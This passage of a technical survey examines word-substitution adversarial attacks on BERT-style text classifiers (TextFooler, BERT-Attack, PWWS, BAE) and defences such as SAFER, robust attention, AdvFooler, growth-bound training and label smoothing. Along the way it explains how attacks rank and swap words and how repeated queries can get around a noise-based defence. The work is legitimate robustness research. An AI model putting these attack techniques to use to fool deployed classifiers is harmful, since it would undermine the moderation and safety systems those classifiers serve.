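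Neither the sentence similarity threshold nor the word similarity threshold measures meaning directly. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words of AG News texts with random common words, and the average sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same sentence similarity as replacing them with synonyms. Word similarity scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one.

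Very strict thresholds also cause problems. Different forms of one word lie close together in the embedding space, so TFAdjusted often changes only a word's form, as in "market" to "marketed". The grammar checker misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each sentence, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. Hauser and colleagues also found that people accepted some substitutions that scored well below the 0.9 and 0.98 thresholds, and TFAdjusted rules these out. TFAdjusted's low success rate therefore doesn't show that BERT withstands nearly all meaning-preserving substitutions.

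### When the defender knows the synonym list

Some defences are designed for particular word replacements. SAFER averages predictions over copies of a text with synonyms swapped in, while DNE and ASCC train the classifier on mixtures of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. In their original experiments, these defences used the same synonym list as the attacker. Li and colleagues instead gave each side a different list, taking the attacker's from the embeddings that TextFooler uses and the defender's from ordinary GloVe embeddings, which represent a word by the words that tend to appear near it.

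The lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also had entries in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A guarantee depends on how many of the attacker's words the defender had prepared for, which these figures don't measure.

Li and colleagues then repeated the AG News test with a shared list. Undefended BERT had 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler.

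| Defence | Clean, separate lists | Clean, shared list | Under TextFooler, separate lists | Under TextFooler, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 93.8% | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 93.4% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 91.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% |

Knowing the list more than doubled each defence's gain over undefended BERT; SAFER's rose from 12.7 points to 27.5. Clean accuracy fell slightly for all three, so the larger gains did not simply come from better classifiers.

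Li and colleagues recommend separate synonym lists for the attacker and the defender because a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses. Separate lists are right for estimating how well a defence would work against an unfamiliar attacker. A shared list is still useful for testing a certificate, which covers only a stated set of replacements. Comparing a defence that had the attacker's list with one that did not can mislead, because up to 16 points of the difference could come from the list.

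### Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Loose limits help an attack find the classifier's mistakes, but they also let it change the text's meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as many readers would.

Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp, then collected 100 substitutions from each attack. Crowd workers saw a short fragment of the text before and after one substitution, with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly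 agree). The researchers required an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree") to consider a substitution valid.

| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Since most attacks change several words, they next estimated how often every change in a text would be valid. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid substitutions, then

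$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q = 0.24$ gives a 24% chance that a one-word attack is valid, 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed gives an estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, with slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but think the formula still overestimates how many attacks are valid, partly because readers are likely to be less forgiving when many words have changed. There is also reason to expect the opposite error. Suppose 48% of substitutions are valid in half of the texts and none are in the other half. The overall share is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%.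 The ratings of single substitutions are therefore firmer evidence than the 96% to 99% figure.

A text can also lose part of its meaning and keep its correct label. Changing "slow" to "dull" in a film review alters the meaning but leaves the review negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested labels and meaning separately. They showed 378 people short reviews of at most 50 words, some original and others altered by one of nine attacks at default settings. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts.

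| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

TextFooler's texts usually kept their label, though readers often found them odd. The share of BAE's texts that kept their label was close to the 50% that guessing would give on a two-label task. The BERT-Attack result is lower than the 85% its developers found on IMDB. Length may explain part of the gap, because a long review gives readers more clues to its verdict.

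The same study casts doubt on the word budget as a safeguard. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts with 0% to 40% of their words changed and found no correlation between the share changed and whether people gave the correct label. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious and preserved less of the original meaning. A smaller budget may therefore produce more natural text but still allow a single substitution that reverses a verdict.

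Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, replaced human judges with a trained detector and required every altered text to be classified as natural. On single sentences from film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 80.5% to 35.2%, and BERT-Attack's from 84.7% to 13.9%. But the detector was trained on texts produced by the same attacks, so it may have blocked some changes because they were typical of the attack rather than because a reader would object to them.

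These results make accuracy under attack a less reliable upper bound on robust accuracy, because some of the altered texts should not count as allowed. When a substitution turns a positive review negative and the classifier labels it negative, the usual score counts a correct answer as a failure. A loose similarity rule can therefore make a classifier look less robust than it is. A small query budget can have the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel out.

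### What a real attacker has to preserve

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want, rather than require attacks to preserve meaning exactly. A spammer, for example, needs the offer and the link to reach the reader, but can tolerate clumsy wording around them. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as they can understand it. Chen, Gao and colleagues also assembled Advbench, a collection of security tasks, and proposed a simple attack based on hand-written rules.

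How much of the original text an attack must preserve depends on its purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that hate speech fails in its purpose if it no longer reads as hateful, and that awkward vocabulary can give away a phishing email. Attackers' goals can therefore justify looser rules on grammar, similarity and the number of changed words, but they don't justify counting a text as a successful attack when its correct label has changed. For a film review, keeping the correct label is hard to separate from keeping the meaning, since the classifier only has to detect the opinion. The low human accuracy on BAE's texts therefore remains a problem even under looser rules.

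### Settings in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still set very different limits on the attacker. The table compares four of these papers with the 2021 benchmark. One, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), is a newer benchmark of defences. Another, *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), tests CLIP, a model that matches texts with images.

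| Study | Attack | Main settings | Toolkit defaults unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2021) | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger | $K = 50$; 10% or 30% of words; similarity 0.84; $KL$ queries | No, shared limits added |
| Wang and Lin (2025) | TextFooler, TextBugger | For TextFooler: $K = 50$; word cosine 0.5; sentence cosine 0.878; no word budget | Yes, TextAttack |
| Enhos and colleagues (2025) | BERT-Attack, as a comparison | $K = 48$ | $K$ matches TextAttack's default |
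| Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) | Charmer, which edits characters | One character; up to five in one AG News test | Not a word substitution attack |
| Singh and colleagues (2026) | Their own genetic attack | No limit on similarity or part of speech | Own attack |

Wang and Lin kept the defaults to follow earlier practice, and ran the attacks on whole test sets instead of samples. They note that TextAttack and OpenAttack, two common toolkits, contain no attacks developed after 2020. A defence can therefore do well in a 2025 benchmark without facing any recent attack. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided word substitutions because these often change the meaning of a text. They cite a 2023 attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its changes altered the meaning.

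Two scores against the same attack may not be comparable, because the attack's settings can differ. In TextAttack, BERT-Attack may change up to 40% of the words, and the minimum sentence similarity is only 0.2. With those settings, Hauser and colleagues measured a 79.4% success rate against a BERT classifier with 94.6% clean accuracy on AG News, which leaves about 19% of texts correctly classified. Li and colleagues used stricter limits and a BERT classifier with almost the same clean accuracy, and found that 27.2% of texts were still correctly classified. This difference of about eight points is larger than the 5.5 points that ASCC gained over undefended BERT against BERT-Attack in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

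## Making the network less sensitive to a single word

A word substitution changes a few input vectors, and the network's layers carry that change forward to the scores. Some defences try to weaken the change as it passes through the layers. The defender can change how attention layers combine words, add noise to the hidden states, or train the network so that its outputs are less sensitive to its inputs. These methods don't rely on a list of the attacker's synonyms, which could be incomplete.

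### Attention as a weighted average

In an attention layer, every position in the text collects information from all positions. Position $j$ supplies a value vector $v_j$, and the layer gives that vector an attention weight $a_j$. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average

$$z = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, start from the fact that this average also solves a least-squares problem. It is the point $z$ that minimises

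$$\sum_j a_j \,\|v_j - z\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2\sum_j a_j (z - v_j) = 0$. Since the weights add up to 1, $z$ is the weighted average $\sum_j a_j v_j$.

Squared distances make the output sensitive to outliers. If a substitution moves one value vector by $\Delta$ and the attention weights stay the same, the output moves by $a_j\Delta$, where $a_j$ is the weight on that vector, however large $\Delta$ is. On IMDB reviews, Hou and colleagues found that the replacement words used in attacks tended to have vectors farther from the layer's original output than the vectors of the words they replaced.

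Their remedy replaces the squared distance with a penalty $\rho$ that grows more slowly, so the layer now looks for the $z$ that minimises $\sum_j a_j\,\rho(\|v_j - z\|)$. The version that worked best on BERT uses the minimax concave penalty, taken from robust statistics:

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} r - \dfrac{r^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } r < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } r \ge \gamma. \end{cases}$$

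The penalty stops growing at distance $\gamma$, so a vector farther away than that has no influence on the output.

No simple formula gives the minimum, so the layer approaches it in rounds. It starts from the ordinary average $z^{(0)}$ and computes for each vector a correction weight

$$w_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z^{(k)}\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\; 0\right).$$

It then takes a new average with these corrections:

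$$z^{(k+1)} = \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}.$$

Hou and colleagues prove that no round can increase the total penalty, though the process may stop at a local minimum. They use three rounds and $\gamma = 4$ by default. The procedure doesn't change the trained weights, so a defender can add it to an existing classifier without retraining.

### One outlier among five words

Suppose a layer gives five words equal attention, 0.2 each, and their values are single numbers instead of vectors: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.0. The ordinary output is 1.04. If an attacker replaces the last word and its value becomes 5.0, the output rises to 1.84, which is larger than any of the four unchanged values.

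The robust layer starts at 1.84 and computes the corrections with $\gamma = 4$:

| Value | Distance from 1.84 | Correction $w_j$ | Share of the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 26% |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 31% |
| 5.0 | 3.16 | 0.07 | 1.6% |

The outlier's share falls from 20% to 1.6%, and the output moves to 1.13. After the second and third rounds, the output is 1.10. On the original text, the output after three rounds is 1.01. The substitution therefore shifts the robust output by 0.09, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary output.

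The method takes the attention weights as given, but an attacker can change those too. If the replaced word gets 60% of the attention and the other four words get 10% each, the ordinary output is 3.42. The first robust round moves it to 4.09, closer to the outlier, because the outlier has most of the weight.

The layer also cannot distinguish a word substituted by an attacker from an unusual but decisive word chosen by the writer. The word "unwatchable" in a mild review may produce an outlying vector, but a good classifier should respond to it. On LLaMA, a much larger language model than BERT, the concave penalty lowered clean accuracy too much, so Hou and colleagues switched to penalties that treat small distances the way ordinary attention does.

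### Gains without retraining

Hou and colleagues tested the robust layer on AG News with TextFooler at TextAttack's default settings.

| Classifier | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 93.2% | 19.7% | 39.2% | 19.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.4% | 93.7% | 13.0% | 24.4% | 11.4 |
| DistilBERT | 93.5% | 93.9% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 16.1 |
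| ALBERT | 93.0% | 93.8% | 20.6% | 48.9% | 28.3 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained for longer, and ALBERT is a variant with far fewer weights. The gain under PWWS was 13.1 points for BERT and 5.4 for RoBERTa. Hou and colleagues did not run BERT-Attack. A BERT classifier trained on TextFooler's outputs reached 42.1% under TextFooler. Adding the robust layer raised this to 56.8%, so the two defences seem to fix partly different errors.

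The method slows prediction. The next table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler and its average running time for different numbers of rounds, all with $\gamma = 4$.

| Rounds | Under TextFooler | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attention) | 19.7% | 6.1 ms |
| 1 | 26.8% | 9.0 ms |
| 2 | 33.9% | 11.7 ms |
| 3 | 37.8% | 14.3 ms |
| 4 | 37.2% | 17.3 ms |
| 5 | 39.2% | 19.9 ms |

The headline figure of 39.2% requires five rounds, which more than triples the running time. The default of three rounds gives most of the benefit at 2.3 times the original running time. The number of rounds matters more on IMDB, where BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.8% to 16.5% with three rounds and to 22.1% with five.

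Some of the paper's summary results combine numbers from different settings. On RTE, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, the summary lists robust DistilBERT at 63.3% clean accuracy and 28.2% under TextFooler, but no single setting in the detailed results achieves both. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the classifier had 63.3% clean accuracy and 9.4% under attack. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it had 56.0% and 28.2%. Reaching the higher robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy from the ordinary classifier's 62.5% to 56.0%.

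The gains also depend heavily on how many words the attacker may change. Hou and colleagues varied the word budget for ALBERT on AG News:

| Word budget | Ordinary | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.7% | 67.6% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 49.4% | 54.2% | 4.8 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 49.7% | 15.2 |
| 40% | 25.7% | 48.9% | 23.2 |
| No limit | 20.6% | 48.9% | 28.3 |

Stricter rules on similarity also reduce the gain. With no word budget, raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the gain from 28.3 points to 3.7. This fits the mechanism, since a close synonym probably produces a nearby vector, which the layer is unlikely to discount. The robust layer helps most against many distant replacements, which are also the most likely to change a text's meaning. It would probably help very little against an attacker who changes four words of an average news text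 and uses only close synonyms.

### Noise that misleads the search

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, a defence that makes the network's scores a less reliable guide for the attacker but leaves the network as sensitive as before. AdvFooler adds new random noise to the network's hidden states every time the classifier runs. In BERT, it adds the noise to the classification marker's vector after each attention layer.

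Score-based attacks rank words by how much the correct label's score falls when a word is missing. Write $h(x)$ for the hidden state of a text and $g_y$ for the rest of the network, which turns that state into the score for label $y$. If the noise $v$ is small and has variance $\nu$ in each coordinate, the score becomes approximately

$$g_y(h(x)) + \nabla g_y(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

The importance of word $i$ is a difference between two such scores, each with its own noise. On average it keeps its true value $I_i$, but it now varies from one measurement to the next with variance

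$$\nu\left(\|\nabla g_y(h(x))\|^2 + \|\nabla g_y(h(x_{\setminus i}))\|^2\right).$$

(Hoang and colleagues print the two norms without the squares, but the variance requires them.)

Suppose that hiding one word really lowers the score by 0.30 and hiding another lowers it by 0.20, and that the noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the measurements then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the attack ranks the two words in the wrong order 24% of the time. The noise also makes it harder to compare replacement words. An attacker who averages ten repeats of each query would get the order wrong only about 1% of the time, but would need ten times as many queries.

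AdvFooler is one of the few defences in this group with results under BERT-Attack. Hoang and colleagues followed the limits of the 2021 benchmark.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, with noise | BERT-Attack, ordinary | BERT-Attack, with noise | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.2% | 93.7% | 46.5% | 53.4% | 338 → 753 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.1% | 91.9% | 8.9% | 40.7% | 367 → 2,645 |
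| RoBERTa, AG News | 95.1% | 94.2% | 47.3% | 57.8% | 373 → 767 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2% | 92.7% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 440 → 3,142 |

The gain is far larger on IMDB, perhaps because a long review gives the attack many more words to rank wrongly. Classifying the IMDB test set with BERT took 77 seconds instead of 75, so the defence costs almost nothing to run. Hoang and colleagues chose the noise so that clean accuracy would fall by at most one point, and in all four cases it did. (They print 95.1% as the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT on AG News, but every change they list for a defence starts from 94.2%, the figure in the table.)

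These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers, even papers that use the same limits. Undefended BERT kept 46.5% accuracy on AG News under BERT-Attack here, but 27.2% in the benchmark of Li and colleagues. That 19-point difference is almost three times AdvFooler's gain of 6.9 points.

AdvFooler makes the classifier more robust only if it still helps against an attacker who allows for its noise. Hoang and colleagues modified TextFooler to average the classifier's answers to repeated queries. On AG News, this attack ran out of queries under the original budget and left 70.2% of texts correctly classified, compared with 50.1% for the ordinary attack. With ten times the budget, it cut accuracy to 41.0%. Undefended BERT had 36.8% accuracy under the ordinary attack, so only about four points of AdvFooler's 13-point gain remained. More of the gain remained on IMDB, where accuracy was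 41.2% with the larger budget, compared with 11.9% for the undefended model. A still larger budget might reduce IMDB accuracy further.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Hoang and colleagues gave HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, full access to the network's weights. When HotFlip attacked the noisy classifier on AG News, 60.8% of texts were still classified correctly, compared with 37.7% for ordinary BERT. When it prepared its texts on the network without noise, the noisy classifier got 48.3% right. More than half of the gain therefore came from disrupting the attack's search. The rest may come from texts that had only just crossed into the wrong label, since a little noise can move them back.

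AdvFooler can still be useful where queries are expensive or limited, and it combines well with other methods. On AG News, adding it to a BERT classifier trained on shifted embeddings raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 52.0% to 63.2%. But its scores against ordinary attacks reflect how hard it is to find a harmful text more than how many such texts exist.

### Bounding how fast the output can change

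A defender can also train the network to respond less to any change in its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025) do this with growth bound matrices in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. They applied the method to a convolutional network (CNN), which passes small filters over runs of three to five words; an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words; and S4, a newer sequential network whose core is linear.

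Let $F$ be a part of the network with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F_i$. A matrix $M$ is a growth bound matrix for $F$ if

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i, j \text{ and every input } x.$$

Each entry limits how fast one output can change with one input coordinate. Now shift the input by $\delta$. The mean value theorem says that the change in $F_i$ equals the gradient at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$, multiplied by $\delta$. Since $M$ limits the gradient everywhere,

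$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

If an output's sensitivity is at most 0.5 to its first input and 2 to its second, and a word substitution shifts those inputs by 0.4 and 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. A single sensitivity limit for both inputs would have to be the larger bound, 2, which gives a maximum change of 2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.0.

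For a CNN, the entries of $M$ are the largest filter weights that connect an input coordinate to an output. For S4, they follow directly from the layer's matrices. The LSTM is harder because its derivatives depend on gates whose values change with the input, so Bouri and Saoud compute the range of each gate and combine the worst cases.

Training then minimises

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{ce}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij},$$

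where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\beta$ sets how much weight the penalty gets. On IMDB, this cut the sum of the entries from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the text in opposite directions, and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a CNN.

Training with this method is faster than training with interval bounds, which track the range of every value in the network. On IMDB, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 25 seconds instead of 4 minutes 53 seconds for the BiLSTM, and 2 seconds instead of 5 for the CNN. Prediction needs no extra computation because the penalty applies only during training.

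The reported gains are large. On IMDB, the BiLSTM's accuracy under PWWS rose from 0.2% to 76.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, accuracy under PWWS rose from 12.2% to 67.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.0%. S4 gained less, reaching 49.4% under PWWS on IMDB.

On IMDB, the new method reached 84.3% with both networks under the particle swarm attack, around eight points more than under PWWS. For each of the other four defences, results under the two attacks were within two points of each other. Swarm search is usually the stronger attack, so it is worth checking whether the new method may have been tested against a weaker configuration of it than the others were.

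### What the bound proves

Bouri and Saoud report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, which they put 16.7 points above training with interval bounds. Both figures come from the particle swarm attack on the BiLSTM, under which interval-bound training scored 67.6%. The 90.7% that Bouri and colleagues later reported for Yahoo comes from the same attack, as does the first-order method's 67.3%, over which they state a lead of 23.4 points. Neither paper computes an accuracy from its bound, so neither gives a certified accuracy in the usual sense.

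The bound could in principle support one. If $F$ gave the final scores, no substitution could raise label $k$ above the correct label $y$ as long as

$$F_y(x) - F_k(x) > \sum_j (M_{yj} + M_{kj})\,|\delta_j|,$$

with each $|\delta_j|$ set to the largest shift that the allowed words can cause. Counting the texts that pass this test for every wrong label would give a true lower bound on robust accuracy.

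There are two obstacles to a useful certificate. For the LSTM, the matrix covers only the last step of reading in each direction. A word near the start of a review affects that step through the memory, so a certificate would have to account for its influence through every step in between. For the CNN, the sum includes the effects of all changed words, although each output depends on the strongest match among windows of at most five words. A tighter bound would count only the changed words inside one window. With 20 substitutions spread across a review, the sum could be several times too large, and few texts might be certified.

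The penalty may still work well in practice. A smaller $M$ does limit the part of the network it covers, and the results under attack suggest a real effect. The evidence for it is accuracy under particular attacks, the same kind of evidence that exists for other untested defences.

### The BERT comparison

Bouri and Saoud also report that a classifier built on BERT has 90.6% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 92.1% on clean text. That is double the 45.3% they list for the best adversarially trained model and 80 points above undefended BERT.

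The loss of only 1.5 points under attack is surprising because the penalty acts only on a smaller network that takes its input vectors from BERT, whose own weights stay fixed. One changed word can alter BERT's vectors at every position, and nothing in the training limits those changes. By comparison, S4 with the same penalty fell to 52.6% under TextFooler.

The rows of that comparison may also come from different experiments. Bouri and Saoud ran their own classifier on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings, but they don't state the source or attack limits of the other rows. The 45.3% is for a method that Li and colleagues introduced in their benchmark, and the undefended classifier has the same clean accuracy as theirs, so several rows probably come from there. If so, the attacker could change only 10% of the words when those models were tested, but had no such limit against the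 new classifier. That difference would favour the older methods, so it could not explain why the new one scored higher.

Other entries in the comparison look less reliable. It lists SAFER at 9.5% under TextFooler, slightly below undefended BERT, but Hoang and colleagues measured 50.5% for SAFER on the same dataset with the same attack. The 90.6% is best treated as unconfirmed until someone tests all of these defences under the same limits.

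### Adding a limit on curvature

A network can have a small gradient at the original text and a much larger one a short distance away. In June 2026, Bouri and colleagues extended the method to second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. Their smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) is a table of numbers $T_{ijk}$ with

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le T_{ijk} \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

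They argue that this helps against searches that look for combinations of words, because second derivatives describe how two changes interact. They combine both limits into the bound

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|,$$

and they describe the resulting guarantee as tighter. As written, it cannot be. The first sum is already a valid bound by itself, because $M$ limits the gradient everywhere, and the second sum is never negative. In the example with two inputs, the first-order bound was 0.4. If every $T_{ijk}$ is 0.5, the second term adds ½ × 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.1)², or about 0.06, and the bound rises to 0.46.

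Second derivatives would help if the first term used the actual gradient at the original text. If that gradient is 0.1 for one input and 0.4 for the other, the first term drops to 0.08 and the whole bound becomes 0.14. The proof derives this sharper version of the bound before replacing the gradient with $M$.

The training penalty adds the sum of all $T_{ijk}$ to the loss, next to the sum of all $M_{ij}$. For the CNN, however, the new term contains no new information about the network. Bouri and colleagues bound each second derivative by the product of two filter weights and the largest curvature of the activation function, which is about 0.77 for the hyperbolic tangent. If $m_{ij}$ is the largest weight through which input $j$ can reach output $i$, then

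$$\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} \approx 0.77\left(\sum_j m_{ij}\right)^2.$$

The $m_{ij}$ are also the entries of $M$, so the "curvature" penalty for a CNN is roughly the square of the first-order penalty, taken filter by filter, and it most strongly penalizes the filters with the largest total weight. That may be why the CNN's clean accuracy fell from 90.2% with the first-order method to 79.4% with S-GBT on IMDB, and from 72.8% to 63.3% on Yahoo. Part of any difference between the two CNNs could also come from their activation functions. The first-order version used ReLU, which is made of straight segments and has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so S-GBT needed a smooth function instead.

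### Which texts the scores count

S-GBT's reported scores under attack cover only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so they can be higher than its clean accuracy, as they are in ten of 12 cases. On Yahoo, the CNN classifies 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly and still classifies 90.7% of those correctly under the swarm attack, which is about 57% of all texts (0.633 × 0.907).

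The comparison with the first-order method depends on whether the other rows follow the same rule, and the evidence suggests they do not. All of them are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where Bouri and Saoud describe the 1,000 texts they attacked as a random sample of the test set and don't mention selecting correctly classified ones. None of the 72 scores under attack in those rows exceeds the corresponding clean accuracy.

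The row for interval bounds lists a CNN with 81.7% clean accuracy on IMDB and 76.0% under the genetic attack. The 76.0% has to count every text to fit the result of Jia and colleagues, who measured 75.0% accuracy on all texts under that attack with the same kind of training and network. If it covered only the texts the CNN classified correctly before the attack, accuracy on all texts would be 62%.

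The next table converts S-GBT's scores to shares of all texts and leaves the first-order scores as reported.

| Network and dataset | Attack | First-order method | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | PWWS | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| | Genetic | 76.6% | 83.0% | 65.9% |
| | Swarm | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | PWWS | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| | Genetic | 77.8% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
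| | Swarm | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo | PWWS | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| | Genetic | 66.1% | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| | Swarm | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | PWWS | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |
| | Genetic | 67.0% | 87.5% | 58.1% |
| | Swarm | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

By this measure, S-GBT does worse than the first-order method in all 12 cases. The gap is less than one point for the BiLSTM on IMDB under PWWS and more than 12 points for the CNN. On Yahoo, the reported improvement was 23.4 points, but this measure shows a loss of about ten points.

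If the first-order scores covered only correctly classified texts, they would need the same conversion. The gap for the CNN on IMDB under the swarm attack would then be the three points calculated earlier, and S-GBT would lead in nine of the 12 cases. The row for interval bounds makes this unlikely, but we would need the raw counts to be sure.

The S-GBT paper also contains a smaller inconsistency. Its study of penalty strengths gives 82.0% for the BiLSTM and 86.1% for the CNN as the best results on IMDB under PWWS, while its main results list 86.1% for the BiLSTM and 80.3% for the CNN.

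Neither paper's main experiments include BERT-Attack. Most of their tests use CNNs and BiLSTMs with fixed word embeddings, where a substitution changes the input vector at only one position. In BERT, the same substitution can change the vectors at every position, so the results for these smaller networks are little guide to how well a BERT classifier would perform with either penalty.

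## Training for softer outputs

Ordinary training produces extreme scores because widening the gap between labels always lowers the loss. With two labels, let $m$ be the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds the other one. The loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y = \ln(1 + e^{-m}),$$

which shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct label toward 100%, even on texts that the network already classifies correctly. Label smoothing, flooding and temperature scaling each change the loss to relieve that pressure. They need no altered texts, no synonym list and no new architecture, and they add little to the cost of training.

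### Spreading the target over the other labels

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all $n$ labels. It turns the usual targets $y$ of 1 and 0 into

$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

With two labels and $\alpha = 0.45$, the targets are 0.775 and 0.225. The loss is now lowest at a margin of ln(0.775/0.225), or 1.24, and rises beyond it. An adversarial variant gives all of $\alpha$ to the label with the lowest current score.

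*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022) tests BERT trained with $\alpha = 0.45$ against TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack, which uses the network's gradients to search for replacement words. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rates with and without smoothing. SNLI, like MNLI, tests whether one sentence follows from another.

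| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0% → 92.1% | 96.4% → 88.9% | 57.1% → 53.4% | 86.4% → 54.1% |
| AG News | 94.8% → 94.7% | 88.3% → 77.5% | 74.8% → 62.8% | 52.7% → 30.5% |
| Yelp | 97.7% → 97.7% | 99.3% → 92.9% | 55.4% → 45.1% | 93.6% → 36.2% |
| SNLI | 89.6% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 74.8% | 99.1% → 91.9% |

Smoothing hardly changes clean accuracy, but most of its robustness gains are modest. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rises from 11% to 21% of all texts. On SNLI, smoothing barely helps against TextFooler or BAE.

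The large gains against SemAttack are less reassuring than they look. An attacker who has the network's weights can also run TextFooler, which still succeeds on 92.9% of Yelp reviews. In addition, SemAttack balances the size of its changes against their effect on the classifier's scores. Smoothing compresses those scores, which may disrupt that balance without making the network more robust.

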